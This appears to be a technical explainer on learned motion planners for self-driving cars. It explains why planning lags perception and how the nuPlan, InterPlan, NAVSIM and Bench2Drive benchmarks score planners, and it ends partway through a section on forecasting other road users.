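# Learned planning for self-driving cars in traffic with many road users

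## What a planning module does and why it lags behind perception

The planning module of a self-driving car, or planner, is the software that chooses the car's path and speed over the next few seconds. Engineers first built planners from hand-written rules and search algorithms. Rules work poorly across the variety of situations on the road, so many engineers now train neural networks to plan, using recordings of human driving or simulated traffic.

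An unprotected left turn, in a country that drives on the right, is a typical planning problem. The turning car has a green light but no arrow, so oncoming traffic can also go. One oncoming car is about five seconds away, and the turn takes about four. A pedestrian is standing beside the crossing at the far kerb of the side street, where the turn ends. If the pedestrian steps out at the wrong moment, the turning car will have to stop sideways across the oncoming lane.

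Most systems divide the work into four tasks. Perception turns the signals from cameras, radar and lidar (a laser range-finder) into a description of the scene, which might include a car at a given distance and speed and a person at the kerb. Prediction estimates where each road user will go. Planning chooses the turning car's action, which here means waiting, creeping forward or going. Control converts that choice into steering, throttle and braking.

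The car that the planner controls is the ego vehicle, and a trajectory is a sequence of positions and speeds over time. With these terms Hagedorn, Hallgarten and colleagues (2024), in *The Integration of Prediction and Planning in Deep Learning Automated Driving Systems*, write the two middle tasks as formulas. Let $X$ stand for the past states of all vehicles, $I$ for the map and the traffic lights, and $Y$ for future trajectories. In slightly simplified notation, prediction estimates a probability distribution

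$$P(Y_{\text{others}} \mid X, I)$$

and planning is a function that returns one trajectory:

$$Y_{\text{ego}} = f(X, I, Y_{\text{others}}).$$

Planning is in a sense prediction for one special car, the ego vehicle. But a predictor may return several futures with a probability for each, while a planner must choose one trajectory. That trajectory must also lead towards a destination and stay safe when the car actually drives it. The second formula takes the forecast for other road users as given, so it cannot account for an oncoming driver who brakes because the ego vehicle has begun to turn. A model that supplies forecasts for other road users is called a behaviour model. Engineers also use behaviour models to move the other cars in a simulator.

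*End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2023) identifies two problems with dividing the work among modules. The modules have different targets, such as average precision for a detector and safety and comfort for a planner, and errors compound from one module to the next. End-to-end systems are a response to these problems. The paper defines them as fully differentiable programs that take in raw sensor data and output a plan or control commands. "Differentiable" means that training can trace an error in the final plan back through every stage and adjust all the stages together. Some of these systems are a single opaque network, but many keep recognisable parts. UniAD, a much-studied system from 2023, still tracks objects, maps the road and forecasts motion to produce a plan. According to *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), such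 a system is end-to-end because its parts are trained together to improve the final driving behaviour.

A rule-based planner chooses actions using hand-written rules or an explicit search, a learned planner uses a trained neural network, and a hybrid planner combines a learned part with hand-written rules or scoring. The two main ways to train the network are imitation learning, in which it learns to copy recorded human driving, and reinforcement learning, in which it improves by trial and error against a numerical reward. Reinforcement learning is nearly always done in a simulator because it involves trying unsafe actions.

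Tests also come in two kinds. An open-loop test compares a plan with a recording, so the plan has no effect on what happens next. For the left turn, the score might be the distance in metres between the planned path and the one a human driver took. In a closed-loop test, the planner drives in a simulator, where its actions affect what happens next. If it creeps out too far, its next plan has to start from the oncoming lane. The choice of test can change which planner looks best. Rankings on the same tests have also changed, as simple rules beat learned planners in simulation in 2023 but learned planners led by 2026.

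### Why planning is harder to learn than perception

A detector's output is fairly easy to grade, because a person can see whether a pedestrian is standing at the kerb and draw the box. The left turn has no such label. Waiting, creeping and going may each be right, as Guan and colleagues note of unprotected turns in general, and the path in the log is only "one human driver's realization under one interaction history". Treating that path as the only correct answer can produce a dangerous plan. Suppose that after three seconds, half the recorded drivers in this situation were still waiting and the other half had gone 10 metres. The single answer with the smallest average squared error is 5 metres, which nobody drove and which may leave the car standing in the path of the oncoming traffic. Newer planners avoid the averaging by producing several candidate trajectories, but training then has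 to teach the network which candidate to prefer, and the log provides just as little evidence for that.

Feedback also makes planning difficult, because a planner's decisions affect the situations it faces next. A detection error does not by itself change the scene and can be corrected in the next camera frame, but a planning error changes where the car goes. A planner trained to imitate human drivers can drift off the human path into positions that are rare in its training data, where its next output is likely to be worse. Researchers call this covariate shift. Other road users also react to the car. If it edges forward, an oncoming driver may brake or may speed up to close the gap, but a recording in which the car waited contains neither reaction. Even a huge archive of human driving therefore provides little evidence of what would have happened if the driver had chosen differently in the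 same scene.

No sensor can detect much of what matters, either. The pedestrian may be about to cross or may be waiting for a friend, and the two can look identical. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2026) stress in *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* that other road users' goals, and the decisions that follow from them, remain uncertain however good the sensors are. Better cameras help with reading the pedestrian's posture and gaze, but they don't settle whether the pedestrian will cross.

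Finally, the most dangerous situations hardly appear in the data. Safety-critical interactions make up less than 0.03% of real driving time, or about one second per hour, according to a figure from a Waymo dataset cited in *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues, 2026). Engineers use the term "long tail" for the many kinds of situation that are each rare but together cause much of the risk.

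Perception also has to handle rare cases, but it can supplement driving data with general-purpose vision models. *FOMO-3D* (Yang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) found too few construction workers in driving data to train a detector well, and achieved large gains on rare classes by using such models. It is harder to see where a planner could get examples of near misses paired with the right response. Simulation can generate them, but they are only as realistic as the simulated road users' behavior.

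### How far ahead perception really is

This makes it plausible that perception matured first, and recent surveys mostly agree that it did. In *A Survey of Reasoning in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue that the main bottleneck is shifting from perception to reasoning, though they do not regard perception as fully solved. The view is not new, and they cite surveys from 2020 and 2021 that support it. Since their survey is about reasoning, its emphasis on reasoning is to be expected. Ullrich and colleagues make the narrower claim that situation awareness, which lies between sensing and planning, is less settled than sensing or the tracking of a planned path. Situation awareness includes understanding what a scene means and projecting how it will develop.

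Sorting crashes by cause gives more direct evidence. Seyam and colleagues ran DiffusionDrive, an end-to-end system, in NeuroNCAP, a photorealistic closed-loop simulator that stages collision courses with other vehicles. DiffusionDrive had detected the threatening vehicle in 95.9% of its collisions, and a second system, SparseDrive, had done so in 95.8%. Detection was best when the threat came from the side, but DiffusionDrive still crashed in half of those scenarios.

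A vehicle counted as detected if the detector caught it in at least half of its appearances at distances of 5 to 35 metres. Raising that threshold to 70% lowers DiffusionDrive's figure to 89.3%, which does not change the conclusion. However, a box in the right place may still have the wrong speed or heading, and the threats were vehicles, which are among the most common objects in any driving dataset. The result is strong evidence that these two planners mishandle cars that their perception has found, but it provides no evidence about children or fallen cargo.

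Another way to separate the causes is to keep the perception and change the planner. In *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*, Look (2026) froze UniAD's perception and let sixteen textbook planners drive on its output in HUGSIM, a simulator that reconstructs real streets. UniAD's own learned planner hit a car in 182 of 436 runs. In 31 of those, the best textbook planner completed the route with the same perception, so the fault lay with the learned planner. In another 131, both planners hit a car, and the experiment cannot show whether perception or planning was at fault because Look did not repeat the runs with the cars' true positions. The 31 clear cases support the view that planning is the weak part, but they are only about a sixth of the learned planner's crashes.

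*Bench2Drive-Plan* (2026) makes the missing kind of comparison, though for other systems and in CARLA, a simulator with computer-drawn streets. PLUTO is a planner designed to receive the true state of every object. Its driving score fell only from 64.74 to 61.37 out of 100 when it received features learned from camera images instead. Giving true object states to VAD, a camera-based system, raised its score from 44.31 to 48.76. Changing VAD's planner while keeping the camera input raised the score more, from 44.31 to 56.38. For these models in this setting, the design of the planner mattered more than the quality of its input.

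Perception is less reliable on real streets. In nuScenes, a standard dataset of recorded drives, the usual scoring merges children, police officers, construction workers and strollers into a single pedestrian class, so a good average can hide poor results on individual groups. *SemLT3D* (Vo, Vo and colleagues, 2026) scored camera-only detectors on 18 separate classes. With the smaller of two image networks, its improved detector reached a mean average precision of 29.59%, against 26.97% for the version it built on. Weather and small objects also make perception harder. *Cognitive Dual-Process Planning for Autonomous Driving with Structured Scene Knowledge* (2026) tested a driving system on six sets of unusual scenes. The system's perception and planning scores were lowest on traffic signs and second lowest in poor visibility. Rain and snow obscured small obstacles, and the signs that mattered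 were often tiny or off to the side.

Tests that give the planner a perfect description of the scene ignore the limits of real sensors. The system in *Patronus* (2026) reads object positions directly from its simulator, including the position of a pedestrian behind a parked truck, whom no real sensor on the car would detect. *Patronus* therefore treats its scores as an upper bound on what the system could score with real sensors.

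End-to-end training blurs the line between the two kinds of failure. Zhang, Parkhimchyk and colleagues (2026), in *Perception Modules Meet End-to-End Driving*, describe networks that learn to tie driving decisions to irrelevant background such as sky or buildings, which could count as a fault of either perception or planning. Hiding the background afterwards does not help, because the image network has already mixed it into its description of everything else. Zhang and colleagues used a segmentation model, which labels the parts of an image, as a teacher during training only. All six end-to-end systems they tried improved, by 0.31 to 1.01 points on a planning benchmark. However, *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026) reports that highly detailed scene features help the perception tasks but make the planner overfit, that is, fit its training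 examples too closely to drive well in new scenes.

### What might close the gap

Researchers disagree about the remedy, and the same experiments often serve more than one side.

Some expect planners to improve mainly through scale. Chen and colleagues write that one attraction of end-to-end training is that new abilities may emerge simply from adding training resources. On this view, the rarity of dangerous moments is less of an obstacle, because 0.03% of a million hours of driving is still 300 hours. Sceptics can reply that the right examples matter more than the amount. Seyam and colleagues generated 50 scenes aimed at the weaknesses of each planner, and retraining on a mix of these and ordinary driving cut collision rates from 28.0% to 12.2% for SparseDrive and from 37.5% to 19.2% for DiffusionDrive. DiffusionDrive improved only about a third as much when it trained on the scenes made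 for SparseDrive. More general driving data might miss such weaknesses or might eventually cover them, and results from 50 scenes and two planners are too limited to show which.

Others want explicit structure, with a stated goal, a forecast for each object, and a collision check that engineers can inspect. Using UniAD's perception, Look's best textbook planner raised the driving score from 32.0 to 41.8 out of 100, with the largest gains against standing and oncoming cars. Engineers can also add rules to a learned planner. *Guarded Latent TransFuser with a Risk-Aware Decision Layer* (2026) traces one camera-based planner's failures to both imperfect perception and weak responses to surrounding vehicles. A guarded version, which includes a component that keeps the car's planned footprint inside the road boundary, more than halved the number of scenes with incidents in a test of 3,625 simulated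 scenes. But explicit checks still depend on accurate inputs. Look found no gain against cars that steer at the ego vehicle, because UniAD's forecasts did not anticipate the swerve. UniAD is also an older baseline, and a newer learned system, WA-JEPA, scored 44.9 on the same scenarios.

A third group of papers traces the problem to an earlier stage, either perception or the interpretation of what was perceived. *BeyondSight* (2026) adds a memory for objects that have passed out of view and reports gains over SparseDrive on several tasks with the planner unchanged, but its planning test was open-loop and so cannot show that driving became safer. *CoLT-Drive* (2026) attributes 50.3% of the failures of a small vision-language model (a network trained on images and text) to cases in which the model recognised an object but misjudged what it meant for driving, such as treating a minor item as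 a complete blockage.

In an example from Ullrich and colleagues, a street beside a school and a highway lane next to a queue can have the same free space ahead. But on the street, a school bus is waiting, lessons have just ended, and children may come out between the parked cars, so the legal speed may be too fast. The exchange of inputs in *Bench2Drive-Plan* suggests that better detection alone would not fix planning, at least for the models it covers. It does not test this kind of understanding, because the correct positions of the bus and the parked cars do not include the fact that school is out.

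## How planners are scored and how the choice of test changes the ranking

The finding that simple rules beat learned planners comes from tests on nuPlan, a benchmark built from recorded traffic. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) compared both kinds of planner in nuPlan's three test modes. The rule-based planners scored highest in the two closed-loop modes and lowest in the open-loop mode. The way nuPlan scores a drive explains much of this result.

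### From recorded traffic to a score

*Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) describes the nuPlan benchmark, which draws on 1,282 hours of human driving recorded in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. nuPlan turns these recordings into 15-second scenes. Software labelled the road users after the drives, so it could use later frames to correct earlier ones. The planner receives these labels, a detailed map and the state of the traffic lights, which amounts to almost perfect perception. The data leave out night and heavy rain because the labelling works less well in those conditions. In one experiment, adding realistic errors to the positions and sizes of other road users lowered the score of one learned planner, Urban Driver, only from 0.67 to 0.64. The experiment did not test what happens when a detector misses an object altogether.

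In each scene, the planner gets a route and the last two seconds of traffic, and it returns a trajectory for the next eight seconds. The test mode determines how that trajectory is used.

In the open-loop mode, the score measures how far the planned positions and headings are from the human driver's over horizons of 3, 5 and 8 seconds. An average error of 8 metres or more gets zero for that part of the score. If too many of the plans in a scene stray too far from the recording, the whole scene scores zero.

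In both closed-loop modes, a fixed controller follows the planner's trajectory and a simple vehicle model moves the car. With replayed traffic, all other road users repeat their recorded movements, even if they hit the ego vehicle. With reactive traffic, the other vehicles follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a short formula for following the car ahead. Pedestrians and cyclists still repeat the recording, because Karnchanachari and colleagues considered their behaviour too hard to model. In the left turn from the previous section, the oncoming car would brake once the ego vehicle was in its lane, but the pedestrian would step out only if and when they did in the recording.

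Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, in *Supplementary Material for Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, set out the closed-loop score in full. It multiplies four penalties by a weighted average of four grades:

$$\text{score} = m_1 m_2 m_3 m_4 \times \frac{5T + 5P + 4L + 2C}{16}$$

The grades run from 0 to 1. $T$ is 1 if the car always stays at least about a second away from a collision, assuming everyone keeps the same speed and heading. $P$ is progress along the route as a share of the human driver's, and $L$ measures how well the car keeps to the speed limit. $C$ is 1 if acceleration and similar quantities stay within comfortable limits.

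The score is multiplied by four penalties, each of which is normally 1. The first falls to 0 if the car causes a collision with a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist, and to 0.5 if it hits an object such as a traffic cone. The second falls to 0 if the car leaves the drivable area, and the third falls to 0 if it covers less than 20% of the distance the human driver covered. The fourth falls to 0.5 if the car drives more than 2 metres against oncoming traffic, and to 0 if it drives more than 6.

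A car that covers 80% of the human's distance and brakes too sharply for comfort, but is otherwise faultless, scores $(5 + 4 + 4 + 0)/16 = 0.81$, or 81 on the usual scale of 0 to 100. It would score 41 if it also clipped a cone, and 0 if it touched a pedestrian. A planner's final score is the average over all scenes. A scrape at walking pace lowers the score as much as a fatal crash, so the average is a poor measure of how severe the failures are.

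### The Intelligent Driver Model

IDM dates from 2000. In nuPlan it moves the surrounding vehicles and also serves as a simple planner for comparison. It sets a car's acceleration from its own speed $v$ and the gap $s$ to the vehicle ahead:

$$\frac{dv}{dt} = a\,\bigl[\,1 - (v/v_0)^{\delta} - (s^*/s)^{2}\,\bigr]$$

Here $a$ is the acceleration limit, $v_0$ the target speed, $\delta$ an exponent that controls how the car eases off as it nears that speed, and $s^*$ the desired gap. The desired gap is

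$$s^* = s_0 + vT_h + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}},$$

where $s_0$ is a minimum gap, $T_h$ a time gap, $\Delta v$ the speed at which the car is closing on the one ahead, and $b$ a braking limit. Dauner and colleagues use 1 metre for $s_0$, 1.5 seconds for $T_h$, 1 m/s² for $a$ and 3 m/s² for $b$.

Take a car at 10 m/s with a target of 15 m/s and an exponent of 4, behind another car at the same speed. The desired gap is $1 + 10 \times 1.5 = 16$ metres. If the real gap is 20 metres, the acceleration is

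$$1 - (10/15)^4 - (16/20)^2 = 1 - 0.20 - 0.64 \approx +0.16 \text{ m/s}^2,$$

so the car gently speeds up. At a gap of 12 metres the last term grows to 1.78 and the result is about −0.98 m/s², which is moderate braking. The two effects balance at a gap of about 18 metres. Closing speed matters a good deal. If the car at 20 metres is gaining on its leader by 3 m/s, the desired gap rises to 24.7 metres and the car brakes at 0.72 m/s² instead of speeding up.

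The formula accounts for only one other vehicle. A car controlled by the formula keeps to the centre of its lane, never overtakes, and does not respond to a driver in the next lane who is about to merge.

### How a rule-based planner won in 2023

PDM-Closed, a planner by Dauner and colleagues, runs IDM several times and chooses among the results. It first searches the map for the lanes along the route and predicts that every nearby road user will keep its current speed and direction. It then runs IDM with five target speeds, from 20% to 100% of the speed limit, on each of three parallel paths: the lane centre and one metre to either side. This produces 15 proposals, each four seconds long.

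The planner evaluates the proposals without any learning. It simulates how the car would actually move under each one, using the same kind of controller and vehicle model as nuPlan. It then scores the simulated drives for collisions, staying on the road, progress and comfort, and picks the best. If even that one leads to a collision within two seconds, the car makes an emergency stop.

The table gives the scores that Dauner and colleagues report on 1,118 scenes.

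| Planner | Type | Open-loop | Closed-loop, replayed traffic | Closed-loop, IDM traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban Driver | learned | 82 | 53 | 50 |
| GC-PGP | learned | 83 | 59 | 55 |
| PlanCNN | learned | 64 | 73 | 72 |
| PDM-Open | learned | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| IDM | rules | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed | rules | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| PDM-Hybrid | hybrid | 84 | 93 | 92 |
| Recorded human path | – | 100 | 94 | 80 |

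PDM-Open has the best open-loop score of any planner. It is a small network whose only inputs are the centre line of the route and the ego vehicle's recent motion, so it has no information about other road users. Over eight seconds, staying in the right lane at a plausible speed accounts for most of the agreement with a human driver, and a centre line is enough for that. When PDM-Open controls the car, it suffers from covariate shift and drifts off the road.

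PDM-Hybrid shows that the open-loop score is a poor measure of driving. It uses a network to correct PDM-Closed's trajectory, but only at points more than two seconds ahead, which nuPlan's controller ignores. The open-loop score rises from 42 to 84 while the car drives exactly as before. When Dauner and colleagues had the network correct the first two seconds as well, the open-loop score rose to 87 but the reactive closed-loop score fell to 58. An early version of PDM-Hybrid won the 2023 nuPlan challenge, which ranked 25 teams by their average over the three modes.

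The human path in the last row of the table scores only 80 in IDM traffic because it is a recording, which cannot brake when the simulated traffic does something the original traffic did not. This score does not show that PDM-Closed drives better than a person.

### Did the test favour the winner?

In the reactive mode, every surrounding vehicle follows the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), the same formula that generates PDM-Closed's proposals. Karnchanachari and colleagues concede that this may give an IDM planner an unfair advantage. IDM traffic is also undemanding, and Dauner and colleagues, who developed PDM-Closed, call it unrealistically passive.

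The replayed mode tests this objection, because the other vehicles there do not follow IDM. PDM-Closed scores 93 in it and plain IDM scores 76, both almost the same as in reactive traffic, so the shared formula alone cannot explain the 2023 ranking. But replayed vehicles do not react to the ego vehicle, which makes them far too aggressive, and objects can suddenly appear in front of a planner that gets ahead of the recording.

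PDM-Closed had another advantage, even in the replayed mode, because it chooses among its proposals with a close copy of nuPlan's scoring formula, including the weights. The learned planners were trained to match human trajectories but graded on collisions and progress. Plain IDM doesn't use the scoring formula either, yet its score of 77 also beat the best learned planner's.

### What changes when the traffic is learned

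*nuPlan-R*, by Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025), keeps nuPlan's scenes and scoring but replaces the IDM vehicles. A neural network moves the vehicles most likely to interact with the ego vehicle, chosen by distance, relative speed and heading. The others repeat their recorded movements. Peng and colleagues ran existing planners in both kinds of traffic, on a random set of scenes and on a hard set focused on unusual ones.

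| Planner | Random scenes: IDM traffic → learned traffic | Hard scenes: IDM traffic → learned traffic |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 91.64 → 90.62 | 75.19 → 67.33 |
| IDM (rules) | 72.42 → 70.75 | 62.26 → 57.49 |
| Diffusion Planner (learned) | 83.21 → 88.46 | 68.83 → 75.70 |
| PlanTF (learned) | 78.86 → 84.98 | 60.34 → 73.41 |
| RasterModel (learned) | 68.64 → 66.28 | 52.44 → 51.12 |
| Recorded human path | 75.86 → 94.25 | 68.80 → 85.85 |

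PDM-Closed leads by about two points on the random scenes, but Diffusion Planner and PlanTF both overtake it on the hard scenes. The comparison dates from November 2025, so it does not include TerraZero or DriveRL, the 2026 planners that a later section covers.

PlanTF beats PDM-Closed on the hard scenes because it earns more points in the scenes where it scores above zero, not because it crashes less. Peng and colleagues report that PDM-Closed scores above zero in 80.9% of the hard scenes and PlanTF in 79.4%. Dividing each planner's average score by that share gives an average in those scenes of about 83 points for PDM-Closed and 92 for PlanTF. Diffusion Planner does better than PDM-Closed on both measures, scoring above zero in 84.2% of the hard scenes and averaging about 90 points in them.

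Learned traffic might favour learned planners, just as IDM traffic can favour IDM planners. Diffusion Planner and the traffic model are both diffusion transformers, which produce trajectories by gradually removing noise from random ones. Peng and colleagues also had Diffusion Planner drive the ego vehicle when they measured how realistic their traffic was. The jump in the human path's score, from 68.80 to 85.85 on hard scenes, suggests that the learned traffic stays close to the recording. A planner that has learned to imitate human drivers may then benefit, because the other road users do roughly what they did around a human driver.

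Realistic traffic would also produce the same jump, since the human drove that path safely among real people. Other measurements support the claim that the learned traffic is realistic. Its distribution of times to collision is about four times closer to the recordings than that of IDM traffic, by Peng and colleagues' measure, and its variety of paths nearly matches real traffic. Learned planners do not all gain from it, since RasterModel's scores fall slightly. There is good evidence that IDM traffic inflated PDM-Closed's scores on hard scenes, but weaker evidence on how much of Diffusion Planner's gain would remain in real traffic. Running the same planners against several unrelated traffic models would help to settle this, because an advantage that comes from the planner and the traffic model sharing a type of network should disappear with some of them.

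### InterPlan and the scenes that nuPlan lacks

A planner that cannot change lanes scored 92 on nuPlan, which suggests that its scenes are easy. To find harder scenes within the benchmark, Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues (2024), in *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?*, first collected the 51 in which PDM-Closed scored below 60. The simulator was at fault in 20, for example because it started the car off the road. In another eight, an IDM vehicle did something dangerous, such as running a red light. Thirteen involved basic planner errors, such as getting stuck at a stop line, and the remaining ten involved collisions with pedestrians who could not react or with merging vehicles.

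In nuPlan, 28 of the 1,118 scored scenes (2.5%) have faulty simulation or dangerous IDM traffic, so these scenes can lower a planner's score by up to 2.5 points. A one-point difference between two leading planners may reflect luck in such scenes.

Hallgarten and colleagues therefore built their own test, InterPlan, by adding vehicles, people and obstacles to nuPlan scenes or by changing the destination. It has ten scenes of each of eight kinds:

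- a construction zone blocks the lane
- crashed vehicles block the road
- pedestrians step out illegally, for instance at a bus stop
- a parked vehicle leaves just enough room to squeeze past
- a parked vehicle forces the car into the oncoming lane
- the route requires lane changes in light traffic
- the route requires lane changes in medium traffic
- the route requires lane changes in heavy traffic

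In the lane-change scenes, some other drivers brake as soon as the ego vehicle enters their lane, while more assertive ones brake only after it has fully merged. The score adds credit for completed lane changes, and a car that stays stuck behind an obstacle gets zero.

PDM-Closed fell from 92 on nuPlan to 42 on InterPlan, where the learned planners scored only 4 to 25. Hallgarten and colleagues report other results that weaken the case that rules cope better with rare events. PDM-Closed scored zero in the scenes with crashed vehicles. In each of the three groups of lane-change scenes, it scored 62 without once reaching the lane it needed, because it earned points for staying safely where it was. A version of IDM with a lane-changing rule reached the right lane in 52% of these scenes but avoided collisions in only 80%.

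The best result, 53, came from a hybrid in which a language model chose a manoeuvre, such as overtaking or waiting, and PDM-Closed carried it out. With a different language model, the same design scored 40, slightly below PDM-Closed alone. These planners and language models date from 2024 or earlier. InterPlan has only ten scenes of each kind, so a single scene can move a category's score by ten points. It is therefore better at showing which situations a planner handles badly than at comparing two planners precisely.

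### NAVSIM: one plan from real camera images

nuPlan's main tests supply the positions of other road users, so they do not suit end-to-end planners that work from camera images. Closed-loop testing with real images is difficult, because once the car leaves the recorded path, no camera recorded what it would see. NAVSIM avoids the problem by asking for only one plan. The planner receives real sensor data and returns a trajectory, and NAVSIM simulates the car along it for four seconds while the other road users replay the recording. The planner never gets to revise its plan.

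This places NAVSIM between the two usual kinds of test. It checks the plan for collisions instead of measuring its distance from the human path, but the planner does not have to deal with its own earlier mistakes. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, who class NAVSIM as open-loop, give its score as

$$\text{PDMS} = N \times D \times \frac{5T + 2C + 5P}{12},$$

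where $N$ penalises collisions that the car causes and $D$ penalises leaving the drivable area. The other letters have the same meaning as in nuPlan. The PDM in the name stands for "Predictive Driver Model", as in PDM-Closed, and the weights are the ones that planner used to choose among its proposals.

The second version, NAVSIM v2, adds penalties for running red lights and driving the wrong way, and excuses a violation if the human driver committed it too. It also adds a second stage that starts the car from altered positions to test whether the planner can recover. This stage is much harder. On a difficult selection of scenes, a camera-based planner called LTFv6 scored 96.6 for avoiding collisions in the first stage and 79.9 in the second, according to public leaderboard results quoted in *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues,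 2026).

### Bench2Drive: a full drive in a drawn world

Bench2Drive runs in CARLA, a simulator with computer-drawn streets, which can render new camera images wherever the car goes. The planner drives 220 short routes, each built around one of 44 types of difficult event. The driving score for a route is the percentage completed, multiplied by a penalty for each infraction: 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. A car that hits another vehicle, runs a red light and still finishes therefore scores 42, whereas in nuPlan the collision alone would reduce its score to zero. A separate success rate counts only the routes completed without an infraction.

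Scoring rules vary even within Bench2Drive. One version of the protocol multiplies a planner's score by 0.7 if it drives too slowly, while the more common version reports speed separately. The planner Hydra-NeXt scores 65.89 under the first and 73.86 under the second, so anyone comparing published scores has to check which version each paper used.

Wang and colleagues examined whether tests that need less computation predict the Bench2Drive ranking. Among seven planners, the distance between the planned path and the recorded one barely predicted the Bench2Drive driving score. NAVSIM's score predicted it much better, with a rank correlation of 0.90 among eight planners, where 1 would mean an identical order. Of the components of NAVSIM's score, progress had the highest correlation, at 0.83. Collision avoidance reached only 0.45, partly because all eight planners scored between 97.8 and 99.5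 on it.

SafeDrive is the main exception, ranking third on NAVSIM and fifth on Bench2Drive, and the cause is unclear. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to excessive caution, which Bench2Drive penalises. But their figures come from the version of the protocol that leaves slow driving out of the driving score, and SafeDrive makes more progress on NAVSIM than two of the planners that overtake it on Bench2Drive. The correlation of 0.90 is encouraging but imprecise, because it is based on only eight planners and the driving score varies by about five points between runs of the same planner.

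*Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, October 2026) raised more serious doubts about Bench2Drive itself by examining how the benchmark steers the car and measures comfort.

Bench2Drive's default controller calculates one steering angle from the planner's path and another that points towards the next target on the route. If the second angle is smaller, the controller uses it instead. In some scenarios this happened in more than half of all frames. This override can hide a planner's errors, but it can also cancel a swerve around an obstacle. On a set of ten routes used for quick tests, UniAD's driving score fell from 53.42 to 19.76 when Aghajanzadeh and colleagues switched the override off, while VAD's score hardly changed. A program that used no sensor data and drove towards the target at a constant 5 m/s scored 48.57 under the default settings, within five points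 of both planners.

The target was also too far away for these planners. In training it lay about 5 metres ahead, but in the test UniAD's target was typically 65 metres away. Moving it closer raised UniAD's score to 26.06 and VAD's to 59.32. Over all 220 routes, the two corrections together reverse the planners' ranking. UniAD's score falls from the published 45.81 to 37.58, and VAD's rises from the published 42.35 to 46.18. VAD's gain is within the usual variation between runs, but UniAD's loss is larger.

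Bench2Drive's comfort score favours cars that stand still. It applies nuPlan's comfort limits to each second of the drive, so a stationary car always passes, while errors in the code make moving cars fail nearly every time. The code assumes ten measurements per second when CARLA records twenty, and it compares turning rates in degrees with limits in radians, which inflates the rates about 57 times. Across eight planners, the comfort score had a correlation of 0.97 with the time spent stationary. UniAD and VAD, which stood still for almost half the time, had the best comfort scores. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues corrected the errors and divided each route by distance instead of time, which reduced the correlation to 0.06 and moved VAD from first place to fifth.

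The override in the default controller affects only UniAD and VAD among the eight planners tested, so it does not explain the high scores of newer systems. One of these, TFv6, scored 94.47 in the same tests using camera and lidar data. PDM-Lite, a rule-based planner that reads the simulator's true state, scored 96.59. TFv6 learned to drive by imitating PDM-Lite, so their close scores are not an independent comparison of learning and rules.

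## Modelling what other road users will do

Replacing nuPlan's IDM vehicles with learned ones changed which planner scored highest on the hard scenes, so a planner's test result depends partly on the model controlling the simulated traffic. Self-driving cars also use behaviour models while driving, to predict road users' movements over the next few seconds from the last second or so of motion.

A model that forecasts well can still simulate traffic poorly. A forecaster has to cover the likely possibilities, and its output doesn't affect its next input. To simulate traffic, the model has to pick one possibility, move every road user, and continue from the new positions, so small errors build up. *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) turned Wayformer, a strong forecaster, into a simulator by having every road user follow its most likely forecast. With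 two forecasts a second, the traffic scored 0.575 for realism (a later part of this section explains the scale). With ten, it scored 0.338, not far above the 0.287 for traffic that keeps its speed and heading. Although frequent updates should make traffic more responsive, here they gave the errors more chances to compound.

### Several futures, for the whole scene at once

In the left turn from the first section, a pedestrian is standing at the far kerb. Suppose that 5% of pedestrians in this position step out within three seconds. The planner needs both possible outcomes and their probabilities to weigh a small chance of killing someone against a short but certain delay. If it used only the most likely outcome, in which the pedestrian stays put, it would have no reason to slow down. Averaging the two outcomes would place the pedestrian just off the kerb, where almost nobody stops. Some models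 express this uncertainty as a continuous probability distribution over positions, while others return a short list of trajectories with a probability for each.

Good probabilities for each road user are still not enough. Suppose two cars approach a gap between parked vehicles from opposite ends, and there is room for only one. Each car goes first with probability 0.5. The table compares plausible joint behaviour with the result of forecasting each car separately and multiplying the probabilities.

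| Outcome | Joint behaviour | Separate forecasts, multiplied |
|---|---|---|
| Car A goes, car B waits | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| Car B goes, car A waits | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| Both go | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| Both wait | 0.01 | 0.25 |

Each car goes with probability 0.5 in both columns, so a test that scores the cars one at a time cannot distinguish the columns. Yet the separate forecasts put half the probability on outcomes that have a joint probability of only 2%. If the ego vehicle is following car A, its planner would predict a one-in-four chance of a head-on crash and might brake unnecessarily. In traffic simulated from separate forecasts, both cars would end up in the gap in a quarter of such meetings.

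It is difficult to reconcile separate forecasts for each road user afterwards. As Hagedorn and colleagues point out, the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of road users, and many make no sense. Ten road users with six possible futures each give about 60 million combinations. Joint prediction avoids searching through these combinations by estimating a single distribution over whole scenes.

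### What minADE rewards

The usual measure of forecast error is the minimum average displacement error, or minADE. The model returns $K$ trajectories, and the score is the average distance between the recorded path and whichever trajectory came closest:

$$\text{minADE}_K = \min_{k \le K} \; \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left\lVert \hat{y}_t^{(k)} - y_t \right\rVert$$

Here $y_t$ is the recorded position at time step $t$, and $\hat{y}_t^{(k)}$ is the position in forecast $k$. Taking the minimum avoids penalising a model for forecasting a reasonable alternative that did not happen.

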